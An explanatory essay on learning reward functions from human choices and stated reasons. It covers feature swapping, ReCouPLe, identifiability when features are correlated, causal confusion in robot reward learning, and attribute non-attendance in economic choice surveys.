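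This is better evidence than the mushroom simulation because real descriptions are messy. One reads "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", which mentions two features out of eight. If the five possible weights were equally likely, a reward function would have 6.4 relevant features on average. People probably left out many features that counted towards the reward they were describing, since they only had to pick out one flight from three. The data also came from several rounds of feedback, which Peng and colleagues ignored, so a person may have left out something she had mentioned in an earlier round.

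Despite these omissions, the full method did better than learning from choices alone. But this doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed, because the method also used feature comparisons. Those presumably came from the true reward functions, since Peng and colleagues describe the data set as pairing reward functions with descriptions and don't mention any comparisons in it.

Swapping unmentioned features can also produce impossible flights when each airline is a separate feature. Suppose one flight is with American, the other is with JetBlue, and the user mentions only American. Swapping the JetBlue feature produces one flight with two airlines and another with none. A linear model can process this pair, but the label is a guess about a choice nobody could face. Treating the airline as a single feature with four values would avoid this.

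### Features that don't add up

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on splitting a reward into separate contributions from each feature. The forager from earlier likes green only on smooth mushrooms. Offered a smooth green mushroom and a rough yellow one, she takes the green one and says "because it's green". The learner swaps the textures and records that she prefers a rough green mushroom to a smooth yellow one. That label is false because she has no interest in rough green mushrooms, even though her explanation was true of the original pair.

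Feature comparisons run into the same difficulty earlier. Asked which mushroom has the better colour, she can't answer without knowing the texture.

### From words to features

The learner also has to connect the user's words to the features on its list, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge is hard when descriptions are ambiguous. A forager may say she took the "zestier" mushroom. Zestiness isn't one of the six features on the list, but green mushrooms tend to be zestier in the paper's example, so she may mean colour.

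A failed match can leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the description. If the program finds none of the listed features in her description, it treats all of them as unmentioned. One of the new pairs then swaps every feature at once, which turns A into B and B into A but keeps the label, so the label is now the opposite of her actual choice. By the symmetry argument, her choice then pulls every weight towards zero. If the program misses just one relevant feature, the same thing happens to that feature's weight.

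Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues object that methods like this one need a structured list of features, and that researchers have demonstrated them only in limited settings such as linear bandits (one-step decision problems with a linear reward). Their own method needs no such list. In their test with the two cubes, the learner that used reasons as an extra training target was adapted from Peng and colleagues' feature comparisons, without the swaps.

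They offer two ways to treat whatever the user didn't mention. The strict version pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for both examples, which does for a neural network roughly what swapping does for a linear model. The lenient version only requires the stated reason to favour the chosen example more than the rest of the reward does.

In the forager's choice of mushroom A, colour contributes +2 to the gap in reward and the other features contribute −1, because A stinks. If she says only "it's green", the strict version squares that −1 and gives her true reward function a penalty of 1. The lenient version gives it a penalty of −log(e² / (e² + e⁻¹)) ≈ 0.05, on top of the ordinary choice loss. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues recommend the strict version when a few recurring reasons explain most choices, and the lenient one when there are many plausible reasons and the rest of the reward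 varies a lot.

### Features of a text

Swapping the height of two mushrooms is easy because height is a separate entry in a table. Peng and colleagues point out that text is different, and give toxicity as an example. Nobody can swap the toxicity of two replies without changing something else in them.

A language model can try to rewrite the text instead. *RewardExplainer* (2026) includes a prompt for removing one property from a reply while keeping as much unrelated content as possible. The model starts with the phrases that show the property and edits nearby passages if necessary. Tone, length and organisation run through a whole text, so removing them can require changes in several places. If no suitable edit is possible, the model returns nothing. Swapping a property between two replies would be harder still, because it requires two successful edits, removing the property from one reply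 and adding it to the other.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also has a language model rewrite answers to make them better or worse on one attribute while trying to keep the others constant. But it mainly teaches a reward model what to ignore by taking two answers to the same question, attaching both unchanged to an unrelated question, and labeling the pair a tie. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so training corrects a reward model that prefers, for example, the one with bullet points.

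A tie gives the learner less information than a full set of swaps. Suppose two mushrooms that differ by −2 in texture and +1 in height are labeled a tie. The learner can satisfy this label either by giving both features zero weight or by giving height exactly twice the weight of texture, so that the differences cancel. Swapping rules out the second solution because it reverses one difference and leaves the other unchanged. With ties, the learner needs more pairs that combine the features in other proportions to rule it out.

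## Whether the data can separate a relevant feature from one that varies with it

Return to the user who prefers a large red box to a small blue one. Give size a difference of +1 when box A is larger than box B, and colour a difference of +1 when A is redder. Four of her pairs look like this:

| Pair | Size, A minus B | Colour, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 |
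| 4 | −1 | −1 |

The two columns are equal, so the gap in reward is always plus or minus (w_size + w_colour). The choices can identify this sum, but not the individual weights. A user with weights of 2 and 0 behaves like users with 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

The weights of a linear reward are identifiable only if no feature's column is a weighted sum of the others. For example, if the price of a box always equals its size score plus its colour score, the choices can't separate the three weights, even though no two columns are equal.

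### What a penalty or a prior does with equal columns

Suppose the user picks the large red box in 9 pairs out of 10. Without a penalty, the best value for the sum of the weights is log 9 ≈ 2.20. An l1 penalty with β = 0.1 lowers it to log 4 ≈ 1.39. But the penalty is the same whether the 1.39 is all on size, all on colour or split between them, so all of these solutions are equally good. Details of the program's search, such as the order of the features, determine which one it returns. The penalty does, however, rule out weights with opposite signs, such as 2.39 and −1.

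The tie also depends on the units. If the designer scores red as 2 instead of 1, colour can produce the same gap with half the weight. The l1 penalty then gives colour a weight of 0.87 and size a weight of exactly zero. A reader of the output would conclude that size is irrelevant, when only the scale for colour has changed.

A Bayesian learner handles the ambiguity better. Take the spike-and-slab prior with the same settings as for the forager's 20 choices:

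| Relevant features | Posterior after 10 choices, 9 for large red | Posterior after 100 choices, 90 for large red |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.058 | 0.000 |
| Size only | 0.401 | 0.464 |
| Colour only | 0.401 | 0.464 |
| Both | 0.140 | 0.071 |

The inclusion probabilities for size and colour are both 0.54 after 10 choices and still 0.54 after 100. The other 90 choices make it practically certain that at least one of the two features matters, but they don't help determine which. The two inclusion probabilities alone don't show that certainty, so when features are correlated, a program should also print the probabilities of the patterns.

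The probability of "size only" relative to "colour only" stays at its prior value however many choices the user makes. If a language model's ranking makes "size only" three times as probable as "colour only" at the start, and the prior on the weights is otherwise the same, it will still be three times as probable at the end. The language model alone then determines which feature is judged more likely to be relevant.

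### Strong but incomplete correlation

One pair with a large blue box and a small red one adds the row (+1, −1), so the size and colour columns are no longer equal. If the reward has a weight of 2 on either size alone or colour alone, choosing the large blue box multiplies the odds in favour of size by e² ≈ 7.4.

A few such mismatched pairs make both weights identifiable, but the estimates can stay poor for a long time. Suppose only size matters, and a share q of the pairs is mismatched. With many choices, the variance of the estimated size weight is proportional to

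1 / (4q(1 − q) × number of choices)

When half the pairs are mismatched, 4q(1 − q) equals 1. Compared with that case, the learner needs about 5.3 times as many choices for the same precision when one pair in twenty is mismatched, and about 25 times as many when one pair in a hundred is.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state a stronger condition they call latent positivity, which requires every combination of the underlying features to have some chance of appearing in the data. They describe it as sufficient but not strictly necessary. A weaker condition is enough for a linear reward, because the learner can add up effects it measured in different pairs.

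Interactions between features make the requirement even stricter. The theoretical appendix of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a reward that may contain products of attributes, such as "green and smooth". With six yes-or-no attributes, the matrix then has 6 columns for single attributes and 15 for pairs, and the examples have to vary in enough ways to separate all 21.

To measure the effect of correlation, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a data set of language-model replies with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score, and generated choices from it. The reward models saw only the texts. The table gives the percentage of new pairs that they ranked correctly:

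| Correlation between the two scores in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs with the same correlation | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Test pairs with a negative correlation | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

Accuracy hardly changes on the familiar kind of pair but falls by 6.7 points on the other kind, so a developer who tests only on familiar pairs would miss the drop. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third column is close to what a developer would get by default. Both features were relevant here, and the models still had trouble weighing them against each other.

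Correlation can also arise because users choose what they judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated two groups of users, one that judged replies by helpfulness and one that judged them by harmlessness. Each group tended to see prompts that suited its concern. When each group saw only those prompts, all three of their models scored just under 55 per cent at predicting one group's judgements on the other group's prompts. When the groups saw some of each other's prompts, training a model to hide which group was judging improved accuracy.

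### Accurate predictions and failed robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this problem in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In the version extended for the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, they mixed the actions of a trained simulated robot with random actions to produce 324 motions, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a neural network on these labels to learn a reward function, then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

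The tasks were moving a robot arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm:

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

One robot failed 99 times out of 100, even though the network that supplied its reward ranked 93 per cent of pairs correctly. The fault seems to lie in the learned rewards rather than in the robots' training, because in every task the learned reward function scored the failing robot's behaviour above that of the robot trained on the true reward.

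The test pairs came from the same mixture of skilled and random motions as the training pairs, so any feature that varied with success in training also varied with it in the test. But a robot that searches for the highest reward isn't limited to motions from that mixture.

More choices helped in some tasks. As the number of pairs grew from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 0.06 to 0.60 in Feeding but only from 0.00 to 0.01 in Itch Scratching. In Half Cheetah, the learned reward no longer clearly favoured the worse behaviour once there were 7,140 pairs. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task's true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

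They also removed the distractor features, which the true reward doesn't use. This generally improved performance. To see why, they estimated how far the robots' behaviour moved away from the motions in the training data, using a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence (zero means no difference):

| Task | With distractors | Without distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Itch Scratching | 18.7 | 8.6 |
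| Feeding | 4.7 | 7.0 |

In Feeding, removing the distractors didn't help, because the main error was in what the network learned about a relevant feature. Even a perfect list of relevant features can't prevent that kind of error. The reward should rise as the spoon approaches the mouth and fall once the spoon has passed it. The network instead learned that moving the spoon further in one direction was always good, so the robot moved it past the person's head.

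Distractors made Feeding more sensitive to the user's mistakes. When the simulated user sometimes picked the wrong motion, the divergence rose from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors and from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

The 2022 version includes experiments with linear rewards, which are closer to the box example. Tien and colleagues trained a linear reward with an l1 penalty on 2,000 pairs. With only a few hand-made features, such as the distance to the mouth and the amount of food in it, the robot succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time in Feeding and 90.7 per cent in Itch Scratching. Success fell as they added raw measurements such as joint angles, even though the hand-made features remained.

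One of those measurements was the force of the spoon on the person. Every successful feeding involved some contact, while most failures involved none, so the reward function gave force a large weight. The robot learned to press the spoon against the person's head or torso. In Itch Scratching, a similar weight on the total force led the robot to press the tool against its own base.

### Projecting a motion onto the reason

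ReCouPLe, a method by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, tries to prevent this by using reasons that users state, without needing a list of features. A neural network turns a robot's motion into a vector φ, a list of numbers. A language model called T5 turns the task description into a vector θ and the user's reason into a vector ψ. The reward is the dot product φ · θ, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Training changes only the network that produces φ.

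The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Taking the dot product of each part with θ splits the reward into r∥, which comes from the stated reason, and r⊥, which comes from everything else.

Here is an example with two numbers per vector. Let ψ = (1, 0) stand for "the box is larger", and let θ = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose that at some point in training the network represents a motion by the size and redness of the box that the robot picks up:

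| Box | φ | r∥ | r⊥ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Small blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large blue | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Small red | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The user sees only the first two boxes and picks the large red one "because it is larger". The gap of 1.4 is enough for an ordinary learner, even though 0.6 of it comes from colour. ReCouPLe adds up three losses.

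The reason loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on r∥ alone, which here is log(1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.37. It falls as the stated reason explains more of the choice.

The consistency loss keeps the rest of the reward from explaining the choice. The strict and lenient versions described earlier differ in this loss. For these two boxes, the strict version (ReCouPLe-EC) squares the gap in r⊥, which gives 0.36. The lenient version (ReCouPLe-IC) compares the gaps in r∥ and r⊥, which gives log(1 + e^−(0.8 − 0.6)) ≈ 0.60, and adds the ordinary choice loss on the whole reward, which is 0.22.

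The ratio loss is meant to stop the network from basing the whole reward on the reason and discarding everything else it has learned about the task. It applies when |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|) exceeds a limit α. For the large red box this ratio is 0.8 / 1.4 ≈ 0.57, so a limit of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.07.

The projection r∥ equals (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / (ψ · ψ), so if the vectors for the reason and the task description don't overlap (ψ · θ = 0), r∥ is zero for every motion and the reason can't explain any choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues don't discuss this consequence. Their test with cubes avoids the problem because the task description already contains the words "the larger cube". The problem might arise for a forager whose task is "pick a good mushroom" and whose reason is "it's green".

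When a user answers "size" to the question of Basu and colleagues, the answer identifies a feature that is already measured. In ReCouPLe, ψ is only a direction, and the network has to learn what to represent along it. If the larger box is red in every training pair, a network that represents redness along ψ gets the same losses as one that represents size there. A reason in words therefore doesn't separate perfectly correlated features by itself. Separating them also depends on the network's initial tendencies or on other data in which the same reason goes with a different colour.

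### Swapping the colours

The experiment with cubes did include such data. A simulated robot arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for Pick and Pull, and always blue for Place and Push. Each task had 1,000 choices, all correct, and the reason given for each was "the cube is larger". The test swapped the colours.

The table gives the share of colour-swapped pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over three training runs. The first two columns of figures are for training on Pick and Place together, and the other four for training on all four tasks:

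| Method | Pick (of 2) | Place (of 2) | Pick (of 4) | Push (of 4) | Place (of 4) | Pull (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, each task separately | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.540 | 0.987 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Choices, tasks together | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| Adapted feature preferences | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.980 | 0.807 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.773 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.860 |
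| ReCouPLe, lenient | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.807 | 0.867 |

The third method, adapted from Peng and colleagues, adds a Bradley-Terry loss on φ · ψ to the ordinary choice loss. This makes the chosen motion score higher in the direction of the reason, but the rest of the reward can still depend on colour, which is probably why the method helps so little.

In the first row, the data cannot separate the two features because they are perfectly correlated in all four tasks. But the model trained on Push alone handles the swap almost perfectly, while the model trained on Pick alone does little better than guessing. Training can produce the right reward even when many rewards fit the choices equally well.

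With two tasks, the strict variant scores an average of 17 points higher than the same model without reasons. With four tasks, the average advantage shrinks to 1.5 points, and on Pull the strict variant scores lower than the adapted method, lower than the model trained on choices alone from all the tasks together, and slightly lower than the model trained only on choices from Pull. The adapted method's win on Pull is strange because it ranked only 70 per cent of pairs correctly there before the swap. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that robots trained with ReCouPLe's rewards still had a noticeable advantage on Pull.

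Even without reasons, training on several tasks breaks part of the correlation. Across Pick and Place, size always favours the chosen motion, while red favours it in one task and counts against it in the other. A learner with a single set of weights for both tasks could infer that size matters rather than colour. But these models also receive the task description, so they can learn "red when picking, blue when placing" instead. Giving the same reason in both tasks pushes the model towards one explanation for both. The reason and the varied colours work together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

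Reasons helped more when the robot saw camera images instead of a list of colours, sizes and positions. Models trained separately on each task averaged 0.32 after the swap, so they were mostly relying on colour. When all four tasks were trained together, training on choices alone averaged 0.71, the adapted method averaged 0.89, and both variants of ReCouPLe averaged 0.985.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues also tested the strict variant with parts removed, using the original inputs. Without the consistency loss, its average accuracy after the swap fell from 0.872 to 0.726 with two tasks and from 0.878 to 0.745 with four. The last figure is well below the 0.86 for choices alone. Removing the ratio loss as well made little difference. Nearly all of the benefit came from the consistency loss, which forces the unstated part of the reward to be equal, so the method depends heavily on users stating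 everything that mattered.

### Fewer reasons, more choices and a new task

When 25 per cent of the pairs had reasons, the strict variant scored 0.783 on colour-swapped Pick. A model without reasons scored 0.540 when trained on Pick alone and 0.600 when trained on both tasks. The strict variant scored 18 points higher than the second of these, which is the fairer comparison. On Place, it scored 0.940 whether 25 per cent or all of the pairs had reasons.

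These results don't show how many reasons a person would have to give. Each task had 250 reasons, one for each of a quarter of its 1,000 choices, but all of them were the same sentence, which a user could have typed once. In another test, with 16 different wordings, accuracy on Pick rose from 0.820 to 0.867, so the method doesn't depend on one exact phrase. Some of those wordings mentioned the distractor, as in "red cube is larger".

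More choices without reasons helped much less. These are the results for colour-swapped Pick, after training on two tasks:

| Choices per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, tasks together | 0.573 | 0.627 | 0.600 | 0.693 |
| Adapted feature preferences | 0.540 | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.760 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 0.733 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe, lenient | 0.547 | 0.580 | 0.633 | 0.793 |

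On Pick, 200 choices with reasons gave better results than 2,000 without. The advantage was smaller on Place, where the strict variant scored 0.747 with 200 choices and the model without reasons scored 0.767 with 2,000. The scores in the first two rows of the table are still rising at 2,000 choices, although Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues write that the other methods quickly plateau.

A separate experiment tested whether reasons carry over to a new task. The models learned from three tasks: pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it over a wall to a goal. The new task was to lift the puck to the goal with no wall in the way. Here a program drew varied reasons at random, such as "lifts puck cleanly", favouring features that contributed more to the choice. On the new task, the model trained on choices alone ranked 54.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 55.3% for the adapted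 method, 62.7% for the lenient variant and 66.3% for the strict one. Each method was tested on only 100 pairs, so the improvement is encouraging but not firmly established.

Varied reasons favored the lenient variant in a further test with camera images. The preferred motions had a blue background in the task where the robot pushed the puck directly and a grey one in the task where it pushed the puck around the wall. When the backgrounds were swapped, choices alone scored 0.367 and 0.227 on the two tasks, the strict variant 0.713 and 0.760, and the lenient variant 0.793 and 0.900.

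All the choices and reasons in these experiments were synthetic. The simulated user never cited the background and only gave reasons that counted in the true reward. When a program drew the reasons at random, it favoured those that supported the choice but could pick one that counted against it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. Robots that learn from people at home will also encounter other correlations, few of them as simple as two colours that swap between tasks.

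### Choosing between the remedies

Collecting more pairs from the same source separates correlated features slowly when the correlation is strong and not at all when it is perfect. The learner needs different pairs, but showing the user new motions doesn't necessarily separate the features it has confused. Tien and colleagues let the robot train on the learned reward, showed its latest motions to the simulated user, and updated the reward with the answers. After 50 rounds, the reward still ranked test pairs well and the robot still performed badly. Each round updated the robot only briefly, so longer training might have done better.

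Choosing mismatched pairs, in which size and colour disagree, is more efficient than choosing pairs at random. Only mismatched pairs contain information about the difference between the size and colour weights, so if one pair in twenty is mismatched, one chosen deliberately is worth about twenty random ones for this purpose. A program that picks pairs by information gain will choose mismatched ones without special instructions. For language models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly recommend collecting preferences on replies whose features the researchers have deliberately varied.

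Some features are hard to vary separately. A simulator can easily make a large box blue, but completeness is harder to separate from length because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, complete answers are rarely short. The program also has to know that colour might be the problem. If it has no feature for colour, it can't use information gain to choose a blue box.

Another kind of chosen pair keeps the relevant feature equal and varies the distractor, such as two large boxes in different colours. If the user has no preference, the learner adds the row (0, +1) to the matrix with the label "tie", which pulls the colour weight towards zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work from the same year in which training on ties reduced reliance on distractors overall, and it proposes selecting the ties that should reduce it most. A tie is evidence that colour doesn't matter to the user only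 if she labels it herself, because a designer who labels the two boxes a tie has assumed that it doesn't.

The great advantage of asking users for the reason behind a choice is that nobody has to think of the distractor beforehand. A user who says "because it's larger" casts doubt on whether colour, background or anything else that varied with size matters, including features the designer never listed. When size is on the feature list, her answer also gives more information than a choice between mismatched boxes, as the two-hypothesis example showed. But her answer is a report about her own motives, and the reward function has to predict her choices.

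When a program can freely vary a short list of features, chosen pairs therefore seem the safer remedy, though an occasional reason from the user can speed up learning. Reasons seem more valuable for images and text, where nobody can list the possible distractors. The examples still need some variety so that the learner can connect the user's words to the right property.

That is a judgement from separate experiments, because Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared reasons with more choices of the same kind, not with choices about mismatched pairs. A decisive experiment would give real people the same amount of time under four conditions:

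1. They choose between more pairs from the original, correlated source.
2. They choose between pairs in which an experimenter has varied the features at random.
3. They choose between pairs that the program selects by information gain.
4. They choose between pairs from the original source and give a reason, in their own words, for a quarter of them.

All four groups should use the same kind of reward model and state their own preferences, not ones that the researchers assign. Half of each group should work with a learner that has the distractor on its feature list, and half with one that doesn't. The distractor should vary with the relevant feature in the same direction in every task, so that opposite colours don't make the reasons more useful. Each model would be tested on how well it predicts the same people's new choices between pairs that reverse the correlation. If the third group's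 models predicted these choices best even when the distractor was missing from the list, there would be little point in collecting reasons as a way to deal with correlated features. If the fourth group's models did best only when the distractor was missing, designers would know when to ask for reasons.

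## Whether an unmentioned or unused feature is an irrelevant one

Swapping unmentioned features pushes their weights towards zero, and so does the strict version of ReCouPLe. This is correct only if the user left them out because they don't matter to her. Suppose the forager explains choice after choice without mentioning smell. She could have any of these reasons:

| Why she leaves out smell | Does a zero weight fit these choices? | Does it fit her choices elsewhere? |
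|---|---|---|
| Smell doesn't matter to her | Yes | Yes |
| Smell matters less than the colour she named | Only where colour decides | No |
| She hasn't noticed the smell | Yes | Not once she notices it |
| Smell matters only in mushrooms she eats raw, and she is cooking these | Yes | Not for a salad |

If the user ignores the smell of the mushrooms only because she hasn't noticed it, or because she is cooking these ones, more choices of the same kind will only make the learner more confident in giving smell zero weight, which will be wrong in other situations.

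Economists have the same problem with surveys, where a respondent who ignores the price seems willing to pay almost anything. Their work on attribute non-attendance compares the attributes people say they ignored with the ones their choices suggest they ignored.

### Ignoring a cost that certainly matters

Usually nobody knows a respondent's true weights. Mohr and Whitehead (2023), in *External Validity of Inferred Attribute Non-Attendance*, ran a laboratory experiment in which profit determined those weights. 138 students decided whether to produce units of a good, each of which required a pollution permit. The students had to buy every permit in some rounds, and in others they got two free permits that they could use or sell.

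Suppose the good sells for $6 and costs $4 to make, and a permit sells for $3. A student who already owns a permit makes $2 by producing but gives up the $3 she could get for the permit. She therefore shouldn't produce, just as she shouldn't if she had to buy the permit.

The students produced too much when they had free permits. When Mohr and Whitehead fitted one set of weights to everyone, the weight on the value of a free permit was indistinguishable from zero, both for students with real earnings and for those with hypothetical earnings. A learner would conclude that this cost is irrelevant, although every dollar of it reduced the students' profit.

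Mohr and Whitehead then used the model to divide the students into two groups. With hypothetical earnings, one group appeared to ignore permit costs, whether or not the permits were free. With real earnings, the model that allowed for ignored features fitted no better than one that gave the two groups different weights. There were only about 70 students in each condition, so this is weak evidence that people attend to more features when they have something at stake. If they do, that is a problem for reward learning, because a user comparing two simulated drives also has nothing at stake.

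### What people say they ignored

The obvious remedy is to ask. Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, analysed a survey of 205 people in Sydney. Each made 16 choices between their current driving route and two hypothetical ones, and afterwards marked the attributes they had ignored. If these claims were accurate, those attributes should have zero weight for the people who made them. Hess and Hensher estimated separate weights to find out:

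| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Weight, everyone else | Weight, people who said they ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in free-flowing traffic | 13% | −0.081 | −0.093 |
| Time in slow traffic | 16% | −0.100 | −0.058 |
| Running cost | 29% | −0.432 | −0.192 |
| Toll | 9% | −0.473 | −0.184 |
| Variability of travel time | 30% | −0.007 | −0.015 |

All five weights in the last column differ significantly from zero. People who said they ignored tolls or running costs gave them about 40 per cent of the weight that other people did. People who said they ignored free-flow time or variability gave them weights that did not differ significantly from other people's. Hess and Hensher suggest that some people ignored an attribute in only a few of the questions, or said they ignored it when they only considered it less important.

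Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, found a clearer difference among 916 British rail travellers, who made eight choices between three journeys. He assumed that everyone cares about fare and travel time, so he asked only whether they had ignored the other three attributes:

| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Value to everyone else | Value to people who said they ignored it |
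|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved seat | 30% | £5.67 | £1.11 |
| Free wifi | 66% | £5.02 | £1.00 |
| Flexible ticket | 34% | £4.31 | £1.36 |

The values in the last column are again significantly above zero, but they are averages. Everybody who claimed to ignore wifi might pay about £1 for it, or four fifths of them might pay nothing and the rest might pay £5 like everyone else. A learner with a single user needs to know which is true but can't tell from the average.

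In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked people why they had ignored attributes. Some said the attribute made no difference to them, while others had wanted to simplify the choices. Alemu and colleagues conclude that giving every supposedly ignored attribute a weight of zero is inappropriate.

### A class of people with zero weights

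Researchers can also infer from the choices who ignored what. A latent-class model divides people into classes that nobody observes directly. Each class has its own pattern of inclusion indicators, so k attributes allow up to 2ᵏ classes. The probability of one person's choices is then

P(her choices) = sum over classes c of π_c × P(choice 1 | w, z_c) × P(choice 2 | w, z_c) × …

π_c is the share of people in class c, and z_c is the list of ones and zeros that switches that class's weights on or off. The program finds the weights and shares that make everybody's choices most probable. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each class.

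Researchers often use far fewer classes. Mohr and Whitehead had four attributes and so 16 possible classes, but they found that the full model gave unreliable estimates of the shares, so they started with two classes, one for people who attend to all the attributes and one for people who attend to none.

The model resembles the spike-and-slab prior, except that the slab is a single value. This causes problems when people care about a feature to different degrees. Suppose half the foragers in a district give smell a weight of 2 and the other half ignore it. One of them answers ten questions about pairs of mushrooms that differ only by one step in smell, and she picks the better-smelling one six times. The model assigns a probability of 0.91 that she ignores smell.

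If a weight of 0.2 is also possible and all three weights are equally common, the probability of zero falls to 0.44, and 0.2 becomes the most likely weight, at 0.51. The two-class model could not represent someone who cares a little, so she was grouped with the people who don't care at all. More answers help slowly. If her weight is 0.2, it takes about 460 such questions, on average, before the evidence favours 0.2 over zero by ten to one.

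Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, call the use of these models to measure non-attendance "misguided", arguing that the size of the zero class probably reflects ordinary differences in taste as well as people ignoring the feature.

*Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) fitted the two-class version to two older surveys. In one, 906 Florida residents voted on plans to restore a bay, and the model put about a quarter of them in the class with zero weights. Because these people no longer diluted the average, the estimated weight on tax grew by 50 per cent and the weights on the restoration measures by 20 to 28 per cent. The tax weight grew more, so the amount people seemed willing to pay fell by 15 to 20 per cent. In the other survey, the model put 45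 per cent of 485 anglers in the zero class, and some values rose while others fell.

Both two-class models fitted better than a model that gives everyone the same weights. That model is easy to beat, because a second class can also improve the fit by capturing differences in taste or people who answer at random. Hindsley and colleagues acknowledge the confounding with taste and recommend models that include both kinds of variation.

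They also reviewed 70 choice experiments published in six environmental economics journals between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 48 didn't mention non-attendance, and only two made it a main part of the analysis. Earlier reviews that they cite give different estimates of how common it is. A review of 32 articles found that an average of 30 per cent of respondents ignored the cost, while a review of 20 environmental studies found that between 60 and 90 per cent did. These estimates are too far apart to give a learner a starting probability that a user ignores a feature.

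### A distribution of weights for each person

Hess and Hensher use a different method to infer which attributes a person ignores, one that allows for people who care a little. They first fit a model in which each attribute's weight follows a bell curve across the population. Then they use Bayes' rule to update that curve on each person's choices, which gives everyone a separate distribution. They classify a person as ignoring an attribute if the standard deviation of her distribution is more than twice its mean, disregarding the mean's sign. They describe the threshold of 2 as rather arbitrary.

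The next table compares the people this method picked out with the people who said they had ignored each attribute. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the overlap to expect if the two were unrelated:

| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Choices suggest they ignored it | Both | Both, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in free-flowing traffic | 26 | 32 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Time in slow traffic | 32 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
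| Running cost | 59 | 11 | 7 | 3.2 |
| Toll | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Variability of travel time | 61 | 60 | 19 | 17.9 |

The two methods classify nearly the same number of people as ignoring variability, but they mostly pick out different people. Across all five attributes, both methods classify the same person as ignoring the same attribute in 33 cases, compared with about 26 expected by chance.

Hess and Hensher trust the inferred version more because it fitted the choices better and the people it picked out had weights that didn't differ significantly from zero. But the method had selected these people because their choices suggested weights near zero, so estimating the weights again from the same choices was almost bound to give that result. A fairer test would have been to predict choices that weren't used to fit the model.

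The threshold also means different things for different attributes. For variability, the population's standard deviation is about four times its mean, so a person whose choices reveal nothing about how she weighs variability starts with a ratio of about 4, and the method counts her as ignoring it. For tolls the ratio starts at 0.57, so the method would count a person with equally uninformative choices as paying attention. This may partly explain why it found 60 people who ignored variability and only four who ignored tolls.

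Mariel, Hoyos and Meyerhoff (2013), in *Stated or inferred attribute non-attendance?*, tested the method on simulated people, for whom they knew the truth. They generated 300 data sets of 750 responses each, with five questions per person, and had some of the simulated people ignore one of the four attributes. In one version, the same people ignored it every time. In the other, the ignoring was spread at random over the questions. The table gives the percentage of cases that the method classified correctly:

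| Share ignoring the attribute | Same people, threshold of 2 | Same people, best threshold tried | Random questions, threshold of 2 | Random questions, best threshold tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 97.0 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| 20% | 89.0 | 90.2 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| 40% | 67.3 | 90.3 | 73.6 | 77.7 |
| 60% | 43.1 | 93.1 | 55.6 | 80.9 |

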